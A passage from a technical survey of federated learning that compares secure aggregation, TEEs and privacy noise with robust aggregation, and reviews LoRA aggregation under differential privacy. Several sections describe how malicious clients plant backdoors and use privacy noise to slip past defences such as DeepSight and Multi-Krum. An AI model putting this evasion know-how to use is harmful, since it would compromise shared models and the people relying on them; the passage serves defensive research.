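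Lycklama and colleagues consider the limit worthwhile anyway, because an attacker would need to control more than 1 percent of a large phone population to be present round after round. That argument does not apply to ten hospitals, where each takes part in most rounds.

*ByzSFL* (2025) checks more than the size of an update. Its clients calculate how much weight their own updates should get under a robust rule, and prove in zero knowledge that they calculated it correctly.

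### Whom to trust instead

Other designs let somebody check more than size, or check it more cheaply, but each changes whom the clients have to trust.

| Design | What privacy depends on | What becomes visible | What can be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs to one server | Cryptography and enough honest clients | The total | Mainly size |
| Small groups | Honest clients within each group | The total of each group | Groups, by any robust rule |
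| Two servers | The servers not colluding | The total | Mainly size |
| Homomorphic encryption, several servers | At least one honest server | Scaled comparisons of updates | Size, distance, order, similarity |
| TEE on the server | The hardware and the published program | What the program releases | Anything a program can compute |
| TEE on the client | Whatever protects the update afterwards | Which program the client ran | How the client computed its update |

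The server can run secure aggregation within small groups of clients and apply a robust rule to the group totals, which requires no new cryptography. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server assigns groups at random. With groups of ten, only about a third of the groups are free of attackers, so a rule that relies on a clean majority fails. With groups of five, 58 percent are clean. But totals over fewer clients are easier to attack, and Shrikanth and colleagues' attack worked on an average over four clients.

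With two servers, a client can split its number into random parts. C might send 637 to one server and −537 to the other, and neither part alone reveals anything about the 100. Each server adds up the parts it holds, and the servers combine only the totals. They can also work together to check the size of each update, which takes much less work than a proof to a single server. *TAPAS* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2026) uses a variant in which one server gets the encrypted update and the other gets a short key. For 100 clients and 262,144 numbers, a client needed 0.8 seconds, compared with 13.8 for Elsa and 73.4 for Prio, two earlier systems.

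The systems also differ in what a dishonest server can do. Prio protects privacy only if both servers follow the protocol. Elsa protects it even if one server cheats, but that server can fake a failed check and leave an honest client under suspicion. *TAPAS* adds signatures that show who cheated. None of these protections works if the servers pool their data. Finding a credible second operator is also hard. Lycklama and colleagues report from conversations with industry that organisations struggled to deploy such systems, even with an outside non-profit as the second party.

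Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to run Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust, a rule that weights updates by their similarity to one the server computes on clean data. Comparing encrypted numbers is slow, so the servers multiply the differences between updates by a secret number r and then jointly decrypt the results. If r = 7, the updates A = +0.1, B = −0.1 and C = +1.0 give scaled differences of 1.4 (A − B), 6.3 (C − A) and 7.7 (C − B). The servers can use these to sort the updates and discard the extremes.

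It also reveals a good deal. Kasyap and colleagues say that updates stay private unless all the servers collude, which seems too strong for the trimmed mean. A server that controls clients B and C knows that the true difference between their updates is 1.1. It can divide 7.7 by 1.1 to find r, and then calculate A's update exactly. Scaling also leaves the directions in a gradient unchanged, and DAGER works from those directions. Its test might therefore succeed without r on the difference between two clients' gradients, if the two had used few enough tokens.

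The amount of communication depends heavily on the aggregation rule. With 200 clients and only 100,000 weights, Krum required 26 gigabytes, the trimmed mean 5.9 and FLTrust 0.5. With ten clients, Krum required 0.11 gigabytes.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) on the server makes these workarounds unnecessary. A program inside it can decrypt every update, run Multi-Krum or a probe, and release only the result. Google's keyboard system already trains inside TEEs, and Daly, Xiao and colleagues describe Meta's Papaya, in which phones compute the updates and a TEE combines them. Either design could include such a check, though both require trusting the hardware.

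If the clients also have TEEs, as in Intel's OpenFL, the server's TEE can reject any update that the prescribed code did not produce. This would stop C from inventing the number 10,000. The approach works better for hospitals with machines that support TEEs than for a mixed population of phones.

### How far this reaches with language models

Hiding adapters is already practical. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) combines LoRA with homomorphic encryption on models such as Llama 3.2 3B, and reports that encryption adds little computing time and does not reduce accuracy. *FedShield-LLM* (2025) encrypts adapters after removing some of their weights, and *SHE-LoRA* (2025) encrypts only selected parts, leaving the rest readable.

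Pairwise masks also work for adapters, but they may not hide every update when clients train different parts. In *Federated Sketching LoRA* (2025), each client updates only some columns of a matrix, and two clients share masks only for the columns they both train. If only one client trains a column, that column has no mask, and its total is that client's update.

These methods hide updates without checking whether they are harmful. The checks described above have run on much smaller models, with at most 818,000 weights in *RoFL*, *ACORN* and *PRoVeFL*. A rank-8 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3.4 million numbers, only about four times as many. An *ACORN* client needed 296 seconds for about a million numbers. At that rate, it would need 16 minutes per round for the adapter and 26 days for all 8 billion weights. Krum in *PRoVeFL* would need nearly 4 gigabytes per round for ten clients, which hospitals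 could manage.

*zkLoRA* (Shi and Tao, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs to verify an entire LoRA fine-tuning run, including every computation of the gradients and weights, on LLaMA models with up to 13 billion parameters. A client could use such a proof to show that its adapter came from the prescribed training, without special hardware or revealing its text. But the malicious clients in Ye and colleagues' experiment could have supplied valid proofs, since only their training examples were harmful.

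## Privacy noise and malicious clients: a theorem and an experiment

Clients that distrust the server can also use differential privacy, adding random noise to their updates before sending them. Unlike secure aggregation, this gives the server a separate update from each client, so it can still run Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. But these rules work by singling out updates that differ from the rest, and the noise makes even honest updates differ from one another.

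In 2021, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL concluded that privacy noise and robust aggregation are impractical to combine. Two years later, largely the same group proved that combining them can add very little error. Experiments from 2026 nevertheless show attackers using the noise to hide their attacks.

### The case against combining them

In *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) started from a condition that guarantees that a robust rule works. Honest clients' gradients must not vary too much relative to their average. If g is an honest client's gradient and ḡ is its expected value, the condition is

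√(E‖g − ḡ‖²) / ‖ḡ‖ ≤ k

The limit k depends on the rule, the number of clients n and the number of malicious clients f. For minimum diameter averaging, which averages the n − f updates that lie closest together, k = (n − f)/(√8 · f). With 10 malicious clients among 100, k is about 3.2.

Noise increases the left side. Each of the model's d weights gets its own noise, so the variance grows in proportion to d, while clipping keeps the gradient from growing. A client can compensate by computing its gradient on a larger batch, since each example then affects the gradient less and needs less noise to hide it, but the batch has to grow in proportion to √d. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million weights, Guerraoui and colleagues put the minimum at more than 5,000 examples per batch.

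They also trained a model with only 69 weights to recognise phishing websites, using 11 clients, 5 of them malicious. Training worked with batches of 50 under either the privacy noise or the attack alone, but required batches of 500 under both.

Guerraoui and colleagues called this an antagonism rather than a strict impossibility. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a rule may work without meeting it. They also proved that the error can grow in proportion to d under any robust rule, but this growth comes from the noise and occurs even if every client is honest. Measuring the conflict itself requires separating the effect of combining the two goals from the effect of each goal alone.

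### Three costs

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) separated these costs in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*. In their setting, each of n clients holds m records, up to f < n/2 clients are malicious, and the server is honest but curious. The messages an honest client sends during training must together satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy for each record. The error is the difference between the model's average loss on the honest clients' data and the lowest average loss any model could reach on that data.

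They proved that no algorithm that meets these requirements can guarantee an error below the order of

d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

G measures heterogeneity. Its square limits the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the average gradient of all honest clients.

The term d/(ε²nm²) is the error due to privacy alone. One record among m changes a client's average by about 1/m, so hiding it takes noise with a standard deviation of about 1/(εm) in each weight. Squaring this gives a squared error of 1/(ε²m²) per weight. Summing over d weights multiplies the error by d, and averaging over n clients divides it by n.

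The term (f/n) · G² is the error due to malicious clients alone. Honest clients' gradients differ by about G, so a malicious client can send a gradient that is off by that much and still pass for an honest client with unusual data.

The term (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) is the additional error from combining privacy noise with malicious clients. It has the same form as the heterogeneity term, with the noise variance in place of G², because the noise lets malicious clients deviate further without being detected.

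In this example, 100 clients train a model with d = 10⁶ weights, about the size of a small LoRA adapter. Each client has 100,000 records, ten of the clients are malicious, ε = 0.005 and G = 1.

| Cost | Term | Value | Relative to privacy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy alone | d/(ε²nm²) | 0.04 | 1 |
| Both together, extra | (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) | 0.0000004 | 1/100,000 |
| Malicious clients alone | (f/n) · G² | 0.1 | 2.5 |

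The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, so its values are useful for comparing the terms but not for predicting the actual error. The joint term is f/d times the privacy term, whatever the values of ε, n and m. It is therefore negligible relative to the privacy term when the model has far more weights than there are malicious clients, but the privacy term itself grows with the model.

### How the proof works

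Allouah and colleagues prove the three terms separately, using the simplest learning task, estimating an average. They rely on the known limit that any private estimate of the average of m records, each a list of d numbers, has a squared error of at least about d/(ε²m²).

The privacy term comes from a case in which all n clients hold copies of the same m records. The algorithm uses each record n times, which multiplies the privacy loss ε by about √n. Substituting ε√n for ε in the known limit gives d/(ε²nm²).

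The heterogeneity term exists because the server cannot identify the malicious clients. Suppose 80 clients hold the number 0, ten hold +1 and ten hold −1. The honest average is +0.11 if the clients holding −1 are malicious, and −0.11 if the clients holding +1 are. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so its estimate must be off by at least 0.11 in one of them. The squared error in that case is at least 0.012, roughly f/n times the variance among the honest clients (0.099).

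The joint term comes from a case in which one client holds a real dataset of m numbers, f clients hold only −1, and the remaining n − f − 1 hold only +1. Because the algorithm has to be accurate whichever n − f clients are honest, its output also gives an estimate of the real dataset's average. The squared error of that estimate is at most about (n − f)/(f + 1) times the algorithm's error, or eight times in the example with 100 clients. But no private estimate of that average can have a squared error below about 1/(ε²m²). The algorithm's error must therefore be at least about (f + 1)/(n − f) times 1/(ε²m²), which is the joint term up to a constant.

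### An algorithm that reaches the limit

A lower limit might be lower than any algorithm can reach, so Allouah and colleagues also built SAFE-DSHB, an algorithm that comes close to it. Each training step has three parts.

1. Every client computes a gradient for each record in a small batch, clips the gradients, averages them and adds Gaussian noise.
2. It blends the result into a running average of its earlier noisy gradients and sends that average to the server. This technique, called momentum, evens out some of the randomness over time.
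3. The server considers every possible set of n − f clients. For each set, it finds the direction in which the clients' vectors vary most and measures the variance in that direction. It then averages the set for which this variance is smallest.

The server's rule, smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA), keeps d out of the joint term. Noise spreads evenly over all d directions, so its total variance is d times its variance in any one direction. The guarantees for older rules, such as taking the median of each weight, depend on the total variance. With those rules, the joint term gains a factor of d, which in the example makes it ten times the privacy term instead of 1/100,000 of it. The older rules may do better in practice than their guarantees, but nobody has proved it.

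SMEA is far too slow for this example, because at every step the server would have to check all of the roughly 17 trillion ways to choose 90 clients out of 100. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that the computation grows exponentially with the number of malicious clients.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires ε to be at most 1/(4√(2n · ln(m + 1))), which is 0.0052 in the example, an extremely strict level of privacy. The best English model from Google's new keyboard system had an ε of roughly 4, although that guarantee covers everything on a phone and the theorem's covers a single record. Allouah and colleagues say that a different proof would remove the requirement but give a slightly weaker bound. At ε = 0.5, the privacy term would be 10,000 times smaller, so the heterogeneity term would be 25,000 times as large as the privacy term. The joint term would still be 1/100,000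 of the privacy term.

The proof also covers only algorithms whose guaranteed error is small, at most 0.0012 in the example, and it uses data chosen to be as difficult as possible. The matching algorithm requires a strongly convex loss, meaning one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and a known limit on the length of every record's gradient. Neural network losses do not have this shape. Allouah and colleagues also give a guarantee for other shapes, but no lower limit to compare it with.

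### When the clients trust the server

Privacy and robustness conflict here because the clients add noise before the server checks their updates. If a trusted server instead checks the updates first and adds the noise afterwards, privacy and robustness support each other.

Georgiev and Hopkins (2022) showed in *Privacy Induces Robustness* that some private algorithms are automatically robust. When δ = 0, changing one record can multiply the probability of a bad answer by at most e^ε, so changing k records can multiply it by at most e^(kε). Suppose an algorithm with ε = 0.1 gives a bad answer once in a million runs. An attacker who changes 50 records can multiply that probability by at most e⁵, or about 148, so the algorithm still fails less than once in 6,000 runs. The argument works only if δ is zero or extremely small and the algorithm almost never fails without an attack.

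The reverse also holds for many problems. In *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022) turn a robust estimator into a private one. They score each possible answer by the number of records that would have to change for the robust estimator to produce an answer close to it. They pick an answer at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the score rises. Changing one record changes every score by at most 1, so it barely affects the probabilities.

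This conversion does not automatically work for every robust method. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons. Privacy must hold for any data, while robustness makes sense only if the honest data follow some distribution. A private algorithm must also be insensitive to changes in ordinary records, whereas a robust one only has to resist outliers. Hopkins and colleagues likewise limit the equivalence to problems that are "nice enough". Researchers still use the link in both directions, as in *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026).

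Unlike federated training, these results mostly concern estimating a quantity once, from records drawn from one distribution.

### Later improvements

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) presents CafCor, an algorithm that aims for the accuracy possible with a trusted server without requiring one. Clients add some independent noise to their updates, along with noise that cancels between pairs of clients, like the masks in secure aggregation. The server sees only heavily noised individual updates, but much of the noise cancels when it combines them.

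In November 2026, Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) worked out what a trusted server can achieve in federated training. Their paper, *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, protects a client's whole dataset instead of single records. The squared length of the gradient at the final model, which would be zero at the best model, is at least of the order of

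(f/n) · G² + (1 + f/n) · dG² · ln(1/δ) / (ε²(n − f)²)

Malicious clients increase the privacy term by a factor of 1 + f/n compared with training on the honest clients alone. This factor is 1.1 in the example and always less than 1.5. The number of records, m, does not appear because in the worst case all of a client's records are copies of one another, so having more of them does not help.

Xiang and colleagues' algorithm nearly reaches this limit for strongly convex losses, and it uses the trimmed mean, which takes little computation. Before trimming, the server blends each client's message with the previous round's noisy result. This blending reduces how much any one client can change the outcome, so the server can add less noise. Without it, their bound on the error for more general losses grows with the number of rounds.

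Xiang and colleagues quote a guarantee for CafCor in which malicious clients multiply the privacy error by about 11 in the example, compared with 1.1 for their own algorithm. However, CafCor does not require clients to trust the server. Xiang and colleagues also tested both algorithms on two sets of small images, with 250 of 1,000 clients malicious. With privacy noise, the trimmed mean consistently gave more accurate models than CafCor and the other robust rules. The attacks were designed to ruin the model's accuracy and did not include backdoors.

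In *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (March 2026), Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues again consider a server that clients do not trust, but drop the requirements of a bowl-shaped loss and a known limit on gradients. Even the squared error of a simple linear model breaks that limit, because its gradient keeps growing as the model moves away from the best fit. Their algorithm applies momentum twice and clips the changes so that it converges without these requirements. The guarantee therefore comes closer to covering neural networks, but its joint term again grows with the number of weights. They tested the algorithm only on handwritten digits.

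### Noise as a defence against backdoors

These theorems are about how well the model performs on honest clients' data. A backdoor barely affects that performance, so whether differential privacy stops backdoors is largely a separate question. For several years, differential privacy seemed to stop them.

*Your Privacy My Cloak* by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) recounts the earlier evidence. In 2019, Sun and colleagues proposed adding a little noise as a defence and found that it suppressed backdoors without much loss of accuracy. In 2022, Naseri and colleagues found that differential privacy made federated models more resistant to backdoors while keeping them useful. Xie and colleagues added mathematical guarantees in 2023.

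There are good reasons to expect differential privacy to limit the damage malicious clients can do. Clipping stops a malicious client from multiplying its update by 100, and noise can mask what remains. If the privacy guarantee covers each client's whole contribution, the argument about changing k records also applies to k clients. Leaving δ aside, k malicious clients can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε). For three clients and ε = 0.5, the factor is 4.5. At the much larger ε common in practice, the limit offers little protection, even against a single client.

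### Noise as cover

In a June 2026 study accepted for the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Li and colleagues tested what happens when the server also tries to filter out malicious updates. They simulated 120 clients, 30 of which took part in each round. In the main tests, six of those 30 were malicious, and half of each malicious client's data contained the trigger. Honest clients clipped each example's gradient and added noise themselves, as in Allouah and colleagues' setting.

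Li and colleagues used three image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and one of tweets, Sentiment-140. They set ε to 5 for MNIST and the tweets and to 20 for the two CIFAR datasets. They compared attackers that added the required noise, attackers that skipped it, and attackers that used an attack designed to exploit noisy training.

Averaged over datasets and six defences, the purpose-built attack succeeded 90.3 percent of the time. Attackers that added the required noise succeeded 57.5 percent of the time, and those that skipped it 51.9 percent. The success of these two simpler attacks varied widely between defences. The table shows the results for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the percentages of malicious and honest updates that the defence kept.

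| Defence | Attackers add noise | Attackers skip noise | Purpose-built attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepSight | 95.6 (100 / 100) | 10.7 (4 / 100) | 100.0 (100 / 99) |
| FLAME | 69.3 (37 / 59) | 11.4 (2 / 70) | 100.0 (92 / 44) |
| Multi-Krum | 77.5 (36 / 57) | 100.0 (98 / 42) | 100.0 (97 / 42) |
| FreqFed | 12.1 (7 / 69) | 100.0 (98 / 42) | 100.0 (85 / 46) |
| MESAS | 79.6 (88 / 78) | 99.8 (89 / 95) | 98.1 (79 / 84) |
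| FLShield | 82.2 (37 / 40) | 91.9 (45 / 44) | 100.0 (40 / 38) |

A success rate near 10 percent means that the backdoor failed, since there are ten possible digits. DeepSight's results are the clearest evidence that noise hides attackers. It removed 96 percent of the malicious updates that had no noise, but none of those with the required noise. Malicious updates normally resemble one another much more than they resemble honest ones, but the noise reduces the similarity between any two updates to nearly zero.

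Multi-Krum and FreqFed did better when the attackers added noise, contrary to the study's general conclusion that noise hides attackers. When only the honest clients add noise, their updates spread apart and the attackers' updates are the closest together. Multi-Krum then treats the honest clients as outliers and discards more than half of them, so the noise harms the defence even though it doesn't hide the attackers.

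The privacy level affects both how well a backdoor works and how well noise hides it. On MNIST without a defence, attackers that added noise succeeded 77 percent of the time at ε = 1 and 97 percent at ε = 5, so noise noticeably weakens a backdoor only when privacy is fairly strict. At ε = 10, the purpose-built attack failed against Multi-Krum, FLAME and FreqFed because there was too little noise to hide it, but it still succeeded more than 99 percent of the time against the other three defences.

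The purpose-built attack also needs several malicious clients in the same round. When Li and colleagues drew clients at random and 5 percent of all clients were malicious, the attack succeeded 21 to 72 percent of the time on MNIST, depending on the defence. When 20 percent were malicious, it succeeded more than 99 percent of the time against the same defences.

The results for text are weaker evidence than the average suggests. On the tweets, all three kinds of attacker succeeded at least 98 percent of the time against every defence except FLAME, so most of the defences failed with or without noise on the attackers' updates. The models also classified tweets as positive or negative with only 55 to 65 percent accuracy in these tests, where guessing would give about 50. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, accuracy was mostly below 37 percent in the additional tests. An operator would be unlikely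 to release models this inaccurate, even without a backdoor.

### What the countermeasures cost

Li and colleagues considered several ways to stop the purpose-built attack, and each one sacrifices something else.

- The server can discard some updates at random. This reduced the model's accuracy more than it reduced the attack's success.
- The server can add its own noise after combining the updates. On MNIST, this cut the attack success rate from 99.9 to 42.5 percent, but accuracy fell from 88.2 to 11.2 percent, which is close to guessing.
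- Clients can use less noise, which makes malicious updates easier to recognise but weakens privacy.
- The server can set a strict deadline, because malicious clients need time to coordinate. In Li and colleagues' estimate, an honest client needs about 5.9 seconds per round and a malicious one about 6.7. The deadline would also shut out honest clients with slow devices or connections, and the model would then learn mostly from people with better equipment.

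Secure aggregation does not solve the problem either, because it leaves the backdoor in the sum and rules out all six defences.

### Why the theorem and the experiment can both be right

Allouah and colleagues' guarantee covers every possible attack, including the purpose-built one. It is consistent with the 90 percent success rate because the two studies used different aggregation rules. The theorem's guarantee of a small joint loss of accuracy from privacy noise and malicious clients applies only to rules with SMEA's properties. None of the six defences was SMEA, which would be too slow for models of this size.

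Privacy noise can make malicious updates hard to detect with a rule based on distances. Suppose 100 clients send updates with a million numbers each, and every number contains noise with a standard deviation of 1. Ten malicious clients add noise of the same size but also shift their updates by 30 in one chosen direction. The squared distance between two honest updates is about 2 million and typically varies by about 2,800. The shift adds only 900 to the squared distance between a malicious update and an honest one, which is less than the normal variation.

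After averaging, the noise has a squared length of about 10,000, and the malicious shift of 3 has a squared length of 9. The attackers therefore add less than 0.1 percent to the total error from the noise, and total error is the measure used in the theorem. But in the direction they chose, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so their shift is 30 times as large. A backdoor can work by changing the model in a few directions that matter only when the trigger appears. If the trigger never occurs in honest clients' data, the loss on that data may not change at all. An algorithm can therefore satisfy the theorem and still produce a model with a backdoor.

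The conflict also depends on who adds the noise. Li and colleagues point out that if a trusted server adds all of it, individual updates carry no noise for an attacker to imitate. Xiang and colleagues' algorithm works this way, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) could do the same without clients having to trust the server's operator. The filter would then work on updates without noise, but nobody has tested the purpose-built attack in such a system.

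Neither the theorem nor the experiment covers large language models. Li and colleagues' largest image model has about 11 million weights, and their text model only sorts tweets into two classes. A client that fine-tunes a language model usually starts from a model that already works well and adds noise only to a small adapter. The noise behaves differently there because the adapter is a product of two matrices.

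## Low-rank adapters when clients differ and noise is added

A LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix by the product BA, but clients add noise to B and A separately, and the server averages them separately. In *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) traced two problems to this mismatch and proposed FFA-LoRA ("federated freeze A"), which keeps A at its random starting value and trains only B.

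### Averaging the matrices separately

Suppose each adapter matrix is a single number. One client returns B = 1 and A = 1, and the other returns B = 3 and A = 3. Each client's correction to the weight is the product BA, which is 1 for the first and 9 for the second, so the server should add their average, 5. FedAvg averages B and A separately, gets 2 for each, and adds 2 × 2 = 4.

For two clients with equal amounts of data, averaging A and B separately gives an error of (B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂)/4. The error is zero if the clients have the same A or the same B, and it quadruples when both differences double. For example, if the clients' values of (B, A) are (0, 0) and (4, 4), the average correction should be 8, but separate averaging gives 4. Separate averaging can even erase a correction that both clients agree on, since (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both produce a correction of 1 but average to zero.

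Singhal, Ponkshe and Vepakomma (2024) measured this error in real adapters in *Exact Aggregation for Federated and Efficient Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*. The error was larger when clients went through their data ten times instead of three between averages, and it shrank in later rounds.

### Multiplying the noise

As in Allouah and colleagues' setting, clients add the noise themselves and the guarantee covers single records. With noise x on B and y on A, the product becomes

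(B + x)(A + y) = BA + By + xA + xy

If B = 2, A = 3 and both noises are 1, the result is 6 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 12 instead of 6. If both noises are 5, it is 6 + 10 + 15 + 25 = 56. The last term grows with the square of the noise.

In a real adapter of rank r, each number in xy is a sum of r products, so if the noise has standard deviation σ, each number has standard deviation √r · σ². Sun and colleagues calculate that ε = 6 requires σ = 0.99 in a typical run. At rank 8, this makes xy almost three times as large as the noise from fine-tuning the whole matrix.

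That comparison exaggerates the effect on a single step, because training divides the noise by the batch size and multiplies it by the learning rate. With batches of 200, a clipping limit of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step adds noise of about 0.001 to every number, and xy is only 0.3 percent of the noise from full fine-tuning. The product xy can matter once noise has built up over thousands of steps. Noise on A also does harm more directly, because A's gradient is proportional to B, which starts at zero, so A receives only noise in the first step.

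### What freezing A fixes, and what it costs

If A is 2 for both clients and their B values are 1 and 3, the corrections are 2 and 6, which average 4. Multiplying the average B, 2, by A also gives 4, so there is no aggregation error. The noise now enters only once, as (B + x)A = BA + xA. Clients also train and send half as many numbers. Freezing B instead would not work, because B starts at zero and the product would stay at zero.

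The drawback of fixing A is that it determines which input directions the adapter can respond to. Take a weight matrix with two inputs and one output, for which the best correction is (3, 4). At rank 1 with A = (1, 0), the product BA is (B, 0). Training can set B to 3, but it can't correct the second input, so a squared error of 16 remains however long training lasts. *Adaptive Selection of LoRA Components in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version, in which the remaining error is proportional to the squared size of the part of the best correction that lies outside A's directions.

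In theory this loss is severe, because eight random directions out of 1,024 capture, on average, less than 1 percent of the squared size of any given correction. Accuracy drops far less than this would imply, presumably because many different corrections can solve the same task.

### Sun and colleagues' experiments

The main tests used RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million weights, on four classification tasks. The model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI), whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether two questions mean the same (QQP), and whether a passage answers a question (QNLI). Three clients trained rank-8 adapters for 1,000 rounds of ten steps each. Their data differed sharply. In MNLI, 90 percent of each client's examples had the same correct answer, and that answer was different for each client. The table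 gives accuracy for ordinary LoRA and then FFA-LoRA, averaged over 20 runs. The MNLI figures are for kinds of text that were not in the training data.

| Privacy | MNLI | SST-2 | QQP | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 82.5 / 85.6 | 94.3 / 94.3 | 83.5 / 84.4 | 89.0 / 90.4 |
| ε = 6 | 39.7 / 80.0 | 93.7 / 93.7 | 82.1 / 83.3 | 85.0 / 87.3 |
| ε = 3 | 35.9 / 78.7 | 93.3 / 93.6 | 82.1 / 83.0 | 83.9 / 86.2 |
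| ε = 1 | 33.8 / 76.5 | 92.1 / 92.5 | 81.3 / 82.5 | 78.9 / 81.5 |

On MNLI, ordinary LoRA fell almost to 33, the score expected from guessing, while FFA-LoRA lost nine points at the strictest setting. On the other tasks, the gap never exceeded 2.6 points. Ordinary LoRA was more fragile at low ranks. On QNLI at ε = 1, with milder differences between clients, it scored 81.5 at rank 8 but only 58.2 at rank 2, where FFA-LoRA scored 82.6.

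Sun and colleagues also varied how much clients' data differed, without adding privacy noise. On MNLI, the two methods performed about equally well when the data were similar or mildly different, and FFA-LoRA led by three points when the differences were severe. That fits the explanation, but on the other three tasks FFA-LoRA's lead did not grow steadily as the differences increased, and on SST-2 it disappeared. They did not vary data differences and noise together.

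FFA-LoRA is also easier to tune. LoRA multiplies BA by a scaling factor, and ordinary LoRA needs a new learning-rate search whenever that factor changes. When Sun and colleagues instead rescaled the learning rate by formula, ordinary LoRA's accuracy on QNLI fell to about 50 percent, which is chance level, at the two largest factors, while FFA-LoRA's stayed above 91 percent. A new search restored ordinary LoRA's accuracy.

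### Other studies disagree about the gain

Three later studies ran the same comparison while testing their own methods: one by Kim and colleagues, *FedSVD* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025), and *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026). In all four studies, including the earlier one, the clients added the noise. These are their results on MNLI.

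| Study | ε | Clients | Rounds | LoRA | FFA-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 6 | 3 | 1,000 | 39.7 | 80.0 |
| Lee and colleagues | 6 | 6, half per round | 100 | 67.0 | 56.4 |
| Sun and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 1,000 | 35.9 | 78.7 |
| Kim and colleagues | 3 | 6 | 100 | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | 3 | 20, a fifth per round | 100 | 81.0 | 81.7 |

The 40-point advantage does not hold in other set-ups, and in one study it reverses. Lee and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method, one that suited ordinary LoRA, whereas Sun and colleagues searched for a separate rate for each method. Liu and colleagues used a smaller RoBERTa model and the AdamW optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each parameter and may keep the noise in A from overwhelming B. The collapse of ordinary LoRA therefore seems to depend on the training settings.

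Who adds the noise also matters. *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication* (2024) uses differential privacy to protect each client's whole dataset, though not necessarily from the server. In that setting, ordinary LoRA was more accurate than FFA-LoRA on both Reddit posts and photographs.

Without noise, freezing A can lower scores. Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2 3B on commonsense questions with three clients, and FFA-LoRA, which freezes A, scored 77.4 against 83.6 for ordinary LoRA. Sun and colleagues had found that FFA-LoRA did better with LLaMA-7B on mathematical word problems, scoring 17.1 against 15.7.

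### Exact averages and unequal ranks

In FedEx-LoRA, Singhal and colleagues keep both matrices trainable and correct the average instead. The server computes the part of the update that separate averaging leaves out, which is 5 − 4 = 1 in the first example, and adds it to the frozen weight. The model then contains 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. Clients still send only their adapters. The server sends back the correction as two thin matrices whose rank can reach the number of clients times r, so more clients can mean a larger download.

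On the commonsense questions, FedEx-LoRA scored 86.0, close to the 86.4 of a model trained on the pooled data. Singhal and colleagues expected similar success under differential privacy but did not test it. There is reason to doubt this, because exact averaging also preserves the noise exactly. With k clients, averaging the matrices before multiplying them shrinks the xy term by a factor of k, while averaging the clients' finished products shrinks it only by √k. When Lee and colleagues tried FedEx-LoRA at ε = 6, it averaged 60.9 across their tests, below ordinary LoRA's 67.2. It also did worse than ordinary LoRA in their runs without noise, contrary to Singhal and colleagues' results, so Lee and colleagues' settings may partly explain the low score.

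In *FLoRA*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) get the exact average by stacking. The server places the clients' B's side by side and their A's on top of one another. In the example, (1, 3) times (1, 3) gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, and half of that is 5. The clients' ranks can differ, so a phone can train a rank-4 adapter while a workstation trains one of rank 64.

The older way to combine adapters of different ranks is to pad the smaller matrices with zeros up to the largest rank and then average. If only one client in ten has the highest rank, the server divides both its extra columns of B and its extra rows of A by ten, so their product enters the model at a hundredth of its size instead of a tenth. With ranks from 4 to 64 and the Wizard instruction dataset, Llama-7B scored 3.5 out of 10 on MT-Bench with padding and 4.1 with stacking, compared with 4.2 with stacking when all ranks were 16.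 The gap was much larger on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, after training on another dataset (8.0 percent with padding and 29.5 percent with stacking), but guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so neither model had learned much there.

One weakness of FLoRA is that clients start new random adapters every round. Wang, Shen and colleagues trained for at most three rounds, so their tests were unlikely to reveal the problem. When Singhal and colleagues restarted adapters over many rounds, average accuracy fell from 84.4 to 53.5. Lee and colleagues ran 100 rounds and got 56.1 from FLoRA without noise and 59.8 with noise at ε = 6.

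Stacking also sends every client the others' matrices. Wang, Shen and colleagues propose cutting the adapters into rank-1 pieces and shuffling them, which hides who sent each piece but leaves its contents readable. They say the method is compatible with differential privacy but do not test the combination. *Communication-Efficient and Accurate Approach for Aggregation in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) points out that the download in stacking grows with the sum of all clients' ranks.

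*WinFLoRA* (2026) considers clients that differ in both rank and noise level. Its clients add noise to both matrices, so the xy term is present.

### Sharing one matrix and keeping the other

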